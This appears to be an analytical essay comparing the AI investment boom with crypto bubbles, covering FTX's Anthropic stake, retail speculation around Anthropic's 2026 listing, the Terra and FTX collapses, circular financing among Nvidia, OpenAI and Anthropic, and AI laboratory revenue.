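In February 2024, the price of Worldcoin's token more than doubled within about a week after OpenAI showed Sora, its video generator. The main connection between Worldcoin and OpenAI was Sam Altman's involvement in both, and owning the token gives no share in OpenAI. The rise closely resembles the jumps in share prices after companies mentioned blockchain, and it is good evidence that a story about AI can raise a price on its own.

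*Crypto Bubble Check* (Francis, 2026) reports that AI tokens fell 29.7% in the 30 days to 9 November 2026, about three times as much as bitcoin. But small tokens usually fall further than bitcoin in a slump, so the drop is weak evidence about AI companies. The tokens show that crypto traders will speculate on AI, but traders would do that even if AI shares were cheap.

### FTX's stake in Anthropic

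In late 2021 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, invested $500 million in Anthropic for a 13.5% stake, valuing the company at about $3.7 billion. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, writes that Bankman-Fried knew Anthropic's co-founder Dario Amodei through mutual acquaintances and shared his concerns about powerful AI. At the time, Bankman-Fried was also illegally using FTX customers' money for many other bets. FTX collapsed in November 2022.

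FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024 to repay customers. They first agreed to sell most of it for $884 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*. The largest buyer in that sale was a company with links to the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, which bought 16 million shares for nearly $500 million. The whole stake sold for about $1.34 billion.

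By May 2026 investors were paying $589.01 a share for Anthropic, according to Forge's *Anthropic stock*. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share, apparently after splitting each share into ten. On 30 November the shares closed at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). At that price the shares FTX once owned would be worth about $47 billion, or 95 times what FTX paid.

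Reports of this windfall can be misleading. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) applies FTX's 2024 stake of 7.84% to a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But Anthropic has issued many new shares since then, so the same block is now only about 2.5% of the company. Grigera Naón gives a more realistic total of $35 billion, from just before the listing, but says the trading firm Jane Street bought the entire stake. In the first sale, Jane Street bought less than $100 million worth.

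Bankman-Fried says the administrators should not have sold. In hindsight they gave up a fortune, but holding on would have made customers wait for their money while it depended on one young company.

FTX's purchase looks cheap even if Anthropic's current share price is a bubble. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than four times the value that FTX's purchase put on the whole company. The purchase shows that a reckless investor's money can go into a company that then grows enormously. It isn't evidence that crypto promoters are good at picking companies, since FTX made hundreds of investments and people remember this one for how well it did.

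### Does the arrival of promoters signal a bubble?

The argument that it does has roughly these steps:

1. Promoters who profited from crypto have moved into AI.
2. They choose investments that they can resell at a higher price, and care little about what the investments will earn.
3. They therefore gather in bubbles much more often than in sound booms.
4. So their arrival makes it much more likely that AI is in a bubble.

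The first step is true of some prominent funds. The second step is plausible for people who sell tokens and partly true of venture funds, because they also depend on resale. It is mostly false for a salaried developer or a miner who signs a 12-year hosting contract.

The third step seems to me the weakest, because rapid growth attracts promoters whether or not prices are too high. Suppose the chance of a bubble in AI shares is 40% before considering promoters, and that promoters turn up in 95% of bubbles and 80% of sound booms. Their arrival then raises the chance of a bubble only to about 44%. To raise it to 80%, they would have to be six times as likely to turn up in a bubble as in a sound boom. These percentages are guesses, but it's hard to think of a fast-growing industry with easy access to investors' money that promoters stayed away from.

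A new industry can last even if some of its early promoters are dishonest, as the British car industry did. Harry Lawson promoted bicycle companies before moving into motor vehicles in the mid-1890s and launching the Daimler Motor Company in 1896. Many of his ventures did badly for their investors, and a court convicted him of fraud in 1904. Investors would have done well to avoid his share offerings, but it would have been wrong to infer from his arrival that cars had no future, since Daimler went on making them for decades.

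So a promoter's record is better evidence about what they are selling than about the industry. Buyers have reason to worry if someone whose earlier tokens collapsed is now selling AI tokens that carry no claim on revenue, or if a company with no relevant staff or equipment announces a move into AI. Such offerings would be evidence about the whole market if they made up a large share of the money going into AI, but at the moment they don't. Developers changing jobs and miners leasing out their power connections are very weak evidence of whether AI shares are overpriced, since both would also happen in a sound boom.

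### What crypto figures say about AI

Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX, said in November 2026 that some AI share offerings resemble speculative tokens. He warned that heavily indebted AI infrastructure projects could fail within 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *Arthur Hayes Compares Some AI IPOs With Speculative Crypto Tokens* (2026). He compared them to railways and fibre-optic networks, whose builders sometimes went bankrupt while later businesses used the cheap capacity. He argued that AI laboratories have a related problem because the price of what they sell keeps falling.

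Hayes has experience of speculative markets, but he also has a conflict of interest. He invests in crypto, which competes with AI for investors' money, and he was speaking at an event run by the crypto exchange Binance. In the same talk he argued that ordinary banks suit AI agents poorly, a view that favours crypto. His warning about debt is still worth taking seriously because readers can check it against the companies' accounts.

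The comparison with tokens fits Anthropic's offering badly. Its shares carry a claim on future profits, and they closed 17% above the offer price on the first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The average gain in the token offerings that Benedetti and Kostovetsky studied was about ten times as large. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who keeps records of US share offerings, puts the average first-day gain at about 19% since 1980 and about 70% in 1999. Anthropic's first-day gain was therefore ordinary for a US share offering, although the shares fell to $73.85 the following week before climbing back above $100.

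## How much of the AI boom is speculation by retail investors?

Speculation by retail investors is probably a small part of the AI boom, since most of the money AI companies have raised came from large companies and professional funds. But retail investors can still drive up share prices by buying because prices have risen, as they did in crypto, and some now bet on AI with borrowed money.

### Retail investors in bitcoin

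The best evidence on crypto comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022) uses data on downloads and daily users of more than 200 crypto trading apps in 95 countries from August 2015 to June 2022. As bitcoin climbed from $250 in August 2015 to its peak in November 2021, daily users rose from about 119,000 to more than 32.5 million.

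Users tended to arrive after the price had gone up, with an average delay of about two months. Within a country, a 1% higher bitcoin price was associated with about 1.1% more daily users, or 0.9% after controlling for factors such as share prices, the gold price and inflation. This doesn't prove that rising prices attracted people, because new buyers also push up the price.

To separate the two, Auer and colleagues looked at two times when bitcoin fell for reasons that had little to do with app users. In May 2021 China announced a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading, and the price fell 39% in about three weeks. In January 2022 it fell 19% during unrest in Kazakhstan, where many miners had moved. The inflow of new users slowed by 30% outside China the first time and by 15% outside Kazakhstan the second. This makes it more likely that people were reacting to the price, although news of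 the Chinese crackdown could have put off a buyer in Brazil whatever happened to the price, and Tesla also stopped accepting bitcoin that May.

The effect also runs the other way. In a statistical model that estimates both effects, a 15% rise in the price immediately raised the number of users by 3%, and the number kept growing for seven months. A 12% rise in users immediately raised the price by 6%, and the price rose slightly more before the effect faded. Shiller's definition of a speculative bubble includes this feedback.

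Auer and colleagues also conclude that young men responded most strongly to the price. However, their estimates measure changes in the number of users rather than percentage changes. Men under 35 account for about 41% of the total response and about 40% of the users, so their response may look strongest only because they were the largest group.

Most users probably lost money. Auer and colleagues couldn't see individual accounts, so they simulated two simple strategies:

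- **One purchase on the day of the download.** 73% of users downloaded their app when bitcoin cost more than $20,000, which was above its price in October 2022. They would have made a loss.
- **$100 of bitcoin every month from the download onwards.** 81% would have made a loss, and the median user would have lost $431 of the $900 they put in.

These results depend heavily on when they are measured. Anyone who had bought by 2022 and never sold was ahead at the October 2025 peak, but many who bought in 2021 were behind again after the December 2026 crash.

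It is less clear who gained from these losses. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto shocks and retail losses*, looked at the days around the collapses of Terra and FTX in 2022. In both cases, wallets with more than 1,000 bitcoin reduced their holdings, while wallets with less than one bitcoin added to theirs. They infer that large investors cashed out at the expense of small ones. But the changes were no more than a percent or two, and a large wallet may not belong to a large investor, because exchanges keep many customers' coins in a few huge wallets. When FTX failed, frightened customers of other exchanges moved coins to their own wallets, which would produce the same pattern without anyone selling. So the evidence that small investors bought late is much stronger than the evidence that large holders sold to them.

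### Why late buying matters

Investors who buy only because a price has risen are extrapolating past returns. Their purchases raise the price without adding information about future cash flows, so they can widen the gap between price and fundamental value. They also let insiders sell. A founder with a billion dollars in shares or tokens can't spend that wealth until other people buy them, and the buyers then bear the risk. If the price collapses, the losses fall on many households, some of which can't afford them.

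Buying after a price rise can still be profitable. Nvidia's share price nearly tripled in the first half of 2023, and someone who bought at the end of June still had a large gain in November 2026, even after the price had almost halved that autumn. Nvidia's profits had grown enormously in the meantime. Late buying by retail investors is therefore a sign of a bubble mainly when nothing else justifies the higher price.

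### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is a recent test of retail investors' demand for AI shares. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), or about $93.5 billion in total. About 15% of the offering went to retail investors, according to Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). If that percentage applies to the full $93.5 billion, they paid about $14 billion.

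One reason to sell to individuals is that they may pay more. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, who said that individual money is "less sensitive to price" and lets banks set a higher one. But the banks don't seem to have needed retail investors to fill this offering. More than half of about 1,200 institutions that took part received no shares at all, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO* (2026). (Institutions often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to get only some of them, so their orders exaggerate demand.)

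The founders planned to sell $1.75 billion of shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*), less than 2% of the total, and most of the rest of the money went to the company, so the offering wasn't mainly a way for insiders to cash out. The rules on later sales were less favourable to retail investors. Many employees and earlier investors could sell on the first day, although insiders usually have to wait months. Jay Ritter called this unique in an interview with Tully (2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*). Some brokers, however, penalised customers who sold quickly. Fidelity shuts customers out of new offerings for six months if they sell within 15 days, and Robinhood may do so for 60 days if they sell within 30 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*).

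The table compares Anthropic's listing with the June 2026 listing of SpaceX, the rocket company that also runs AI data centres. The trading figures come from Vanda Research, which tracks retail investors, and the last four rows come from the fund company Vanguard.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offering for retail investors | about 15% | about 20% |
| Retail purchases plus sales, first day | $772 million | $669 million |
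| Retail purchases minus sales, first day | $50–60 million (estimate before the close) | $118 million |
| Vanguard's self-directed clients who bought on the first day | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Median purchase | $1,950 | $2,150 |
| Median purchase as a share of the portfolio | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Buyers who put in over half their portfolio | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The $772 million was the most for any listing since Vanda's records began in 2012, but it counts both purchases and sales. If one retail investor sells $100 of shares to another, the total rises by $200, while retail investors as a group own no more than before. Their net purchases were small, and below the $92 million they bought on net of the crypto exchange Coinbase in 2021, although Anthropic was worth about twenty times as much. CFi.CN also reports that retail investors sold other AI shares to pay for Anthropic, and that their buying of Nvidia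 shrank sharply. That looks more like existing investors moving money between AI shares than new investors arriving.

However, first-day trading figures leave out the roughly $14 billion of shares that retail investors received in the offering itself, about 250 times their estimated net purchases that day. Coinbase sold no new shares when it listed, so its retail investors had to buy on the market. Counting the offering, retail investors bought a larger fraction of Anthropic than of Coinbase on its first day. Comparisons of the two booms that use Vanda's figures need to account for this difference.

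The Vanguard data suggest that reckless bets were rare. About one in 20,000 of its self-directed clients put more than half their portfolio into Anthropic on the first day. Vanguard attracts cautious savers, so the proportion is probably higher at brokers such as Robinhood. Timing also mattered a lot, since buyers at the opening price of $111.50 had lost about 20% by the next day's close, while those who paid $83 were still ahead.

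### Borrowed money and leveraged funds

Leverage makes retail speculation more dangerous because lenders can force investors to sell when prices fall. In the United States, margin debt (money that investors borrow from brokers against their shares) passed $1 trillion for the first time in mid-2025, but it was still less than 2% of the value of US shares, roughly the same proportion as at the dot-com peak in 2000. The total includes borrowing against every kind of share and by some professional investors, so it is a poor measure of retail speculation on AI.

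Trading in short-dated options is also an imperfect measure of retail speculation, because professionals use them too, often to protect other investments. An option lets its owner buy or sell at a fixed price until a set date. In 2025, more than half of trading in options on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, was in contracts that expired the same day. Those trades are unlikely to reflect views about what AI will earn in the 2030s, but they aren't all retail speculation either.

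Funds that multiply one share's daily return are easier to connect to AI, since several track Nvidia. Suppose a fund doubles the daily return, and both the fund and the share start at $100. The share falls 10% on Monday, to $90, and rises 11.1% on Tuesday, back to $100. The fund falls 20%, to $80, and then rises 22.2%, to $97.78. The share is level, but the fund has lost about 2.2%, before fees. In general, if the share drops by a fraction $x$ and recovers the next day, the fund ends up with this fraction of its starting value:

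$$(1-2x)\left(1+\frac{2x}{1-x}\right) = 1-\frac{2x^2}{1-x}$$

The loss seems small, but it compounds. If the share fell 3% one day and recovered the next, over and over for a year of 250 trading days, it would end where it started and the fund would lose about 21%. A steady trend has the opposite effect. After two rises of 10%, the share is up 21% and the fund 44%, which helps explain why these funds are popular during booms. According to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026), Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November 2026, so a fund that doubled their return would have lost about 28% that day.

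These funds also amplify price moves slightly. For every $100 of investors' money, a fund holds a $200 bet on the share. After a 10% fall, the bet is worth $180 and the investors' money $80, so the fund has to sell $20 of its bet to restore the two-to-one ratio. The largest fund doubling Nvidia's return held roughly $4 billion of investors' money in late 2025. A 10% fall would have forced it to sell about $800 million, compared with typical daily trading of more than $30 billion in Nvidia shares. Selling on that scale could slightly deepen a fall, but it is far too small to explain Nvidia's price.

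South Korea is the most worrying case. Retail investors there bought leveraged funds and borrowed to invest, according to Baystreet.ca's *How Similar is the AI Bubble to the Dotcom One?*. Samsung and SK Hynix, which make memory chips for AI, made up about half of the country's main share index, so a leveraged bet on the index was largely a bet on AI. Yicai reported in July 2026 that many retail investors turned to contracts for difference after restrictions on leveraged funds. These contracts pay the change in a share's price, and the investor puts up only part of the share's value. In April 2023, forced sales linked to such contracts helped wipe out most of the value of several Korean shares within days. Foreign investors have been pulling out of Korean shares since the index peaked in June 2026, which at least resembles the pattern of professionals leaving while small investors stay.

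### Betting on unlisted laboratories

US law mostly reserves shares in private companies for "accredited" investors, who typically need an income above $200,000 or more than $1 million in assets besides their home. Before Anthropic listed, Forge, a marketplace for private shares, noted that Anthropic would treat any unapproved transfer of its shares, or of an interest in them, as void. So someone who bought an indirect stake through a middleman risked owning nothing.

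Other people bought substitutes. Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, offered perpetual futures on Anthropic, which gain or lose with its expected price, never expire, and give no claim on any shares. Vanda used trading in them to help forecast $250 million of net retail buying on the first day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO could draw record retail buying, Vanda Research says* (2026). That was more than four times its later estimate, so the crypto traders were apparently a poor guide to everyone else. In mid-2025 Robinhood gave European customers tokens linked to OpenAI, and OpenAI responded that they were not equity in the company. (The AI tokens that crypto projects issue usually have even less to do with any laboratory.)

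Perhaps the clearest example of overpricing is Destiny Tech100, a fund that listed in March 2024 with small stakes in private companies such as SpaceX and OpenAI. Within weeks, its shares traded at roughly twenty times the stated value of those stakes. Optimism about AI can't easily justify that price, because equally optimistic professionals could buy similar stakes for a small fraction of it. Easy access justifies some premium, but not one that large. However, the fund had only about $50 million in assets. It shows how a few eager buyers can misprice something scarce, but it is weak evidence about Nvidia's price.

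### People who never chose to bet on AI

Individuals owned most of the early bitcoin, whereas companies and funds paid for most of the early growth of AI laboratories. Anthropic raised about $118 billion before its listing, according to Forge. Tully reports that the company sold another $26 billion of shares privately alongside the public offering, to a group that included Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia. Retail investors supplied roughly 6% of the combined total, including the public offering.

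A forecast of AI investment therefore depends more on whether professional investors keep putting money into AI. Venture funding for AI fell from $226 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, according to Baystreet.ca. A few huge deals dominate these figures, so the apparent decline may be misleading. Without the $65 billion round that Anthropic announced in May, the second quarter would have been weaker than the third.

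Many more people own AI shares without having decided to. Pension funds and index funds buy large companies roughly in proportion to their market value, so they bought more of Nvidia as its price rose. In late 2025 Nvidia was about 8% of the S&P 500. At that weight, its 47.5% fall between 6 October and 20 November 2026 would have cost someone with $10,000 in an index fund about $380.

Cornelli and colleagues found that the 2022 crypto collapses had little effect on share prices or financial conditions, even in countries where many people used crypto apps. A crash in AI shares, by contrast, would reach ordinary retirement savings directly. The losses would still be very uneven, because the richest tenth of US households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that households hold.

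## Does AI money circulate among the same few firms, as crypto money did?

AI money does circulate among the same few firms to some extent. Nvidia, the large cloud companies and a few AI laboratories invest in one another and buy from one another, so part of what a laboratory raises goes straight back to the company that provided it. This is called circular financing. Crypto companies also depended heavily on one another in 2022. When one project failed that May, the losses helped bankrupt half a dozen lenders, funds and exchanges over the next eight months. But crypto's arrangements were much more fragile, because the companies had borrowed against tokens that became almost worthless once people stopped trusting them.

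### Terra

Terra, a blockchain built by the company Terraform Labs, had two linked tokens. UST was a stablecoin, a token meant to trade at one dollar, while LUNA's price floated. Anyone could swap one UST for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, and the software destroyed the UST. If UST slipped to $0.98, a trader could buy one, swap it for $1 of LUNA, sell the LUNA and keep two cents. Those purchases normally pushed UST back to a dollar.

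Most people held UST for the interest. Anchor, a lending service on Terra, paid about 19.5% a year on UST deposits, far more than its borrowers paid in, and Terra's backers made up the difference. By early May 2022, Anchor held around three quarters of the 18.5 billion UST in existence. The roughly 350 million LUNA were worth $28 billion at $80 each, so on paper LUNA more than covered UST.

How many new LUNA a swap creates depends on the price:

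- **At $80,** one UST becomes 0.0125 LUNA. Swapping a billion UST creates 12.5 million LUNA, which adds about 3.6% to the supply.
- **At $0.10,** one UST becomes 10 LUNA. Swapping a billion UST creates 10 billion LUNA, about 29 times as many as existed before the run.

On 7 May large holders began to sell UST and withdraw it from Anchor. People who swapped their UST for LUNA sold the LUNA immediately, which lowered its price, so each further billion UST swapped created more LUNA and lowered the price again. Once LUNA fell below about $53, the original 350 million LUNA were worth less than the 18.5 billion UST they supported. The real threshold was higher, since nobody could sell billions of dollars of LUNA at the quoted price. Past that point, not every UST holder could get a full dollar back, so each had a good reason to sell before the others. A foundation linked to Terraform spent most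 of its reserves, roughly $3 billion and mainly in bitcoin, but did not stop the run. By 13 May there were about 6.5 trillion LUNA, each worth a tiny fraction of a cent.

### FTX and the token it created

Bankman-Fried's company FTX issued its own token, FTT, in 2019. FTT gave discounts on trading fees, and FTX promised to spend a third of its fee income on buying FTT back. Bankman-Fried also owned most of Alameda Research, a trading firm that held a huge amount of FTT and borrowed real money against it.

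On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published figures from Alameda's balance sheet, which listed $14.6 billion in assets at the end of June, including about $5.8 billion of FTT. All the FTT in free circulation was worth only a little over $3 billion, so Alameda could never have sold its holding for close to its stated value. Four days later the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its own FTT, worth more than $500 million. FTT fell from about $22 to about $5 on 8 November. FTX's customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days, but FTX had secretly passed some $8 billion of their money to Alameda. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

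### How the losses spread

Terra and FTX failed six months apart, and a chain of loans connected them. Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund, had put about $200 million into LUNA and lost heavily on other bets. It owed roughly $3.5 billion when a court ordered its liquidation in June 2022. Genesis had lent it $2.36 billion. Voyager, which took deposits from the public, had lent it more than $600 million without collateral and went bankrupt in early July. Celsius, which also took deposits from the public, went bankrupt a week later.

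Frightened lenders then called in their loans to Alameda. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, later testified that it repaid the lenders with FTX customers' money. FTX meanwhile posed as a rescuer and offered the lender BlockFi a credit line of $400 million. By November, Alameda, which had the same owner as FTX, was one of BlockFi's largest borrowers and owed it more than $600 million. BlockFi went bankrupt 17 days after FTX. Genesis followed in January 2023, owing about $900 million to small savers who had lent to it through the exchange Gemini.

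Many of these loans were secured by tokens that became worthless just when lenders needed to sell them, a problem bankers call wrong-way risk. LUNA existed mainly to support UST, and FTT was of little use unless FTX stayed open. A bank that lends against a house can still sell it if the borrower stops paying, because somebody else will want to live there. Unsecured loans to other crypto companies were hardly better, since the borrowers' own assets were often tokens or loans to similar companies.

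### Who funds whom in AI

Noah Smith (2025) observed in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* that nearly every article about fears of an AI bust mentioned the deals between AI laboratories, chip makers and cloud companies. The sums in those articles are often much larger than what anyone has paid or is obliged to pay. The table lists some of the main deals.

| Deal | Announced or reported | What followed |
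|---|---|---|
| Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia chips | Up to $100 billion, September 2025 | Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of shares instead, February 2026 |
| Nvidia guarantees OpenAI's rent on a data centre in Ohio | $250 billion, July 2026 | Nvidia signed a guarantee of at most $105 billion, August 2026 |
| AMD, a rival chip maker, gives OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares for one cent each, and OpenAI buys AMD chips | Up to 160 million shares, October 2025 | OpenAI gets the shares in stages, as it installs chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets |
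| OpenAI rents computing power from Oracle, which buys the chips | About $300 billion over five years, September 2025 | Most payments fall due from 2027, and Oracle is borrowing to build |
| Nvidia supports CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia chips | A promise to buy up to $6.3 billion of unsold capacity, September 2025 | Nvidia also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares, January 2026 |
| Amazon invests in Anthropic, which rents Amazon's computers | $8 billion, 2023–2024 | Amazon bought more shares alongside Anthropic's listing, November 2026 |

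The first $100 billion was proposed in a non-binding letter of intent. By February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling it "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). The guarantee also shrank. *Is There an AI Bubble?* notes that press reports in July had put Nvidia's financing for OpenAI as high as $600 billion. The guarantee Nvidia signed on 17 August pays out only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *How to Read an AI Headline* (2026). It takes effect as each lease starts, and its cap declines over 20 years.

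Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on AI companies' shares in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). *Is There an AI Bubble?* puts Nvidia's stakes in its customers at $99 billion on 26 July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year before. The $99 billion is the value on Nvidia's books, so it can include price rises as well as money spent.

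Google and Amazon each own part of Anthropic and rent computers to it. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, running on Nvidia chips. By the time Anthropic listed, its purchase commitments and leases came to $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due before the end of 2030. That half averages roughly $110 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at $68 billion a year. To meet these commitments, Anthropic needs much higher revenue or much more outside funding, and some of the most likely funders are the companies it would be paying.

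### What the accounts record

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a customer, and the customer spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make, which is about Nvidia's usual margin, and the customer writes off their cost evenly over five years. If the customer earns nothing in the first year, the accounts look like this (ignoring tax and the customer's other costs):

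| | Chip maker | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in and out | −$10bn investment, +$10bn sale, −$2.5bn production | +$10bn investment, −$10bn chips |
| Revenue | $10bn | none |
| Profit or loss | $7.5bn profit | $2bn loss |
| Assets at the end of the year | shares worth $10bn | chips worth $8bn |

The chip maker reports a profit of $7.5 billion, although it has $2.5 billion less cash and no outsider has paid for anything. If one company owned both businesses, it would cancel the sale in its accounts and record the chips at their cost of $2.5 billion. The chip maker can count the sale because it owns only a small stake in the customer. This is legal, and reasonable if the shares are worth $10 billion.

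If the customer then fails and its shares become worthless, the chip maker writes off its $10 billion stake. Over the whole episode it has lost $2.5 billion, the cost of the chips it in effect gave away. Its shareholders could lose far more. If they had expected the $7.5 billion profit to recur every year and valued the company at 20 times its profit, the deal would have added $150 billion to its market value, all of which would be lost.

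The chip maker's real loss also depends on whether anyone else wanted the chips. If other buyers would have paid cash for them, the chip maker gave up a $10 billion sale, but the deal didn't create false demand. If there were no other buyers, only the $2.5 billion was at stake, and the reported revenue was misleading. The first case is more plausible so far because Nvidia's chips have been scarce for most of the boom, but a slump would bring Nvidia closer to the second.

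Accountants treat some of these deals more strictly than others. AMD has to subtract the value of the share rights it gives OpenAI from its revenue, because those rights are in effect a discount. Nvidia buys shares for cash at a price that other investors also pay, so it can normally record the investment and the sale separately. The investors' profits are even harder to compare. For the quarter to September 2025, Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion, mainly because Anthropic's valuation had risen, while Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. The difference came largely from accounting rules. A company with a large enough stake has to record its share of the other company's losses, while the holder of a smaller stake may record changes in the stake's value. Wang and Chen warn that circular financing may also support the valuations of private laboratories.

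Revaluations don't seem to explain Nvidia's recent profit. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and $2.68 on an adjusted measure that leaves out gains on its investments. (The SEC has begun an early inquiry into Nvidia's accounting, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026).)

### How much of the demand is circular?

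Suppliers have long financed their customers' purchases. General Motors set up a lending arm in 1919 so that people could buy its cars on credit, and makers of aircraft and tractors do much the same. The practice is often sound, because a manufacturer knows what its goods are worth and how to resell them. It works as long as customers earn money from someone other than the supplier, as a farmer does by selling grain.

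Lending to customers went badly wrong in the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, a maker of network equipment, had promised customers about $8 billion of credit by 2000, against yearly revenue of about $34 billion. Many of those customers were young companies with few subscribers. When investors stopped funding them, Lucent lost the loans and the future orders.

Nvidia's figures are superficially similar. It spent $58.1 billion on shares in other companies over nine months, about 20% of its $293.6 billion revenue in that period. Not all of that money comes back, because the companies that receive it also pay for staff, electricity and buildings, and some of them don't buy many chips. Huang has argued that the deals aren't circular because Nvidia puts in a little money and "a lot of money comes back". He has a point, since most of what comes back must have come from other investors or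 from paying users. But that outside money also means 20% isn't a safe upper limit on the share of revenue that depends on Nvidia's support. A start-up with Nvidia's backing can borrow several dollars for each one that Nvidia invests, and a guarantee can support a large purchase without Nvidia spending anything at first.

The mix of Nvidia's customers has also changed. In the latest quarter, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, and accounted for more than half of the growth in data-centre sales. Some of these buyers are ordinary companies spending their own profits, but others are the young AI clouds that depend most on outside finance.

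Even Nvidia's sales to the biggest cloud companies depend partly on the AI laboratories. Microsoft disclosed in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of contracted future sales. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Microsoft would need fewer chips, and Nvidia would lose orders from a customer with excellent credit. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". That seems right, and it is also a reason to doubt confident claims that the demand is fake. The best check on demand is how much customers outside the circle pay for AI, and they now pay a lot.

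### Could one failure spread?

The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, examined the financing of data centres in November 2026. It found more than $3 trillion of obligations at seven large technology companies that don't appear on their balance sheets as debt, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. This sounds like a vast hidden web of guarantees, but it mostly isn't. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion:

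- $1.93 trillion of contracts to buy supplies, energy and other goods
- $1.14 trillion of leases that haven't started yet
- $115 billion of guarantees and similar support for other companies

The guarantees are about 4% of the total, or 7% with the one Nvidia signed in August. All these figures are maximums that add up payments over many years without discounting them. The other 93% can also spread losses, because developers borrow against the leases and suppliers against the orders. A company that cancels a contract to save itself passes the loss to those developers or suppliers.

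The Federal Reserve is also concerned that the same companies are often on both sides of a deal. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that chip makers guarantee the resale value of chips that secure a customer's loans, and often own shares in that customer. If the customer fails, the chip maker has to honor the guarantee at the same time as its shares lose their value and the customer's orders stop. The International Monetary Fund called this wrong-way risk in October 2026, and Osmonbekov quotes an analyst who calls Nvidia "double exposed".

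AI has the same kind of risk that ruined crypto lenders, but in a milder form. After a chip's owner goes bankrupt, the chip can still train or run models for someone else, though perhaps at a much lower price. Nvidia also paid for its stakes out of large profits. *This is the problem with the circular AI economy* (Foroohar, 2026) raises the prospect that Nvidia's supplier finance could collapse like a Jenga tower. If Nvidia lost all $99 billion of its stakes and had to pay the full $105 billion guarantee, it would lose about nine months of net income at the latest rate. That would hurt, especially because profits would be falling at the same time, but it probably wouldn't bankrupt the company.

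Others have much less room for error. Oracle recently paid up to 8.65% to borrow $10 billion, and CoreWeave has to keep raising money to build. According to Lichtenberg, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier slices of data-centre debt. The largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that sell-offs can get worse when "it is hard to know where risk resides". That happened in June 2022, when lenders who couldn't tell who had lent to Three Arrows pulled their money from sound and unsound borrowers alike.

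Because of these links, good news from these companies is less independent than it looks. Nvidia's orders, Microsoft's contracted sales and OpenAI's latest funding round may all depend on whether the same investors keep paying for OpenAI's growth. Those investors may be becoming less willing to do so, since by 10 November 2026 OpenAI had taken in $11 billion of a funding round first planned at $30 billion.

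## Does real revenue set AI apart from crypto?

Real revenue does set AI apart from most of crypto. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from people and businesses that wanted to use their products, while most tokens have never earned their holders anything. But some crypto companies also earned billions during booms, then lost much of that income when prices fell. Even lasting revenue doesn't prove that a company is worth its market price.

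### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's figures come from investor documents that reached the press, as reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's come from its share offering documents, which Nolan (2026) summarises in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | about $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
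| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth between the two quarters | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | loss of $10.9 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Customers | more than 100 million paying users, with businesses bringing in about half of revenue | about 80% of first-half revenue from businesses that pay by usage |

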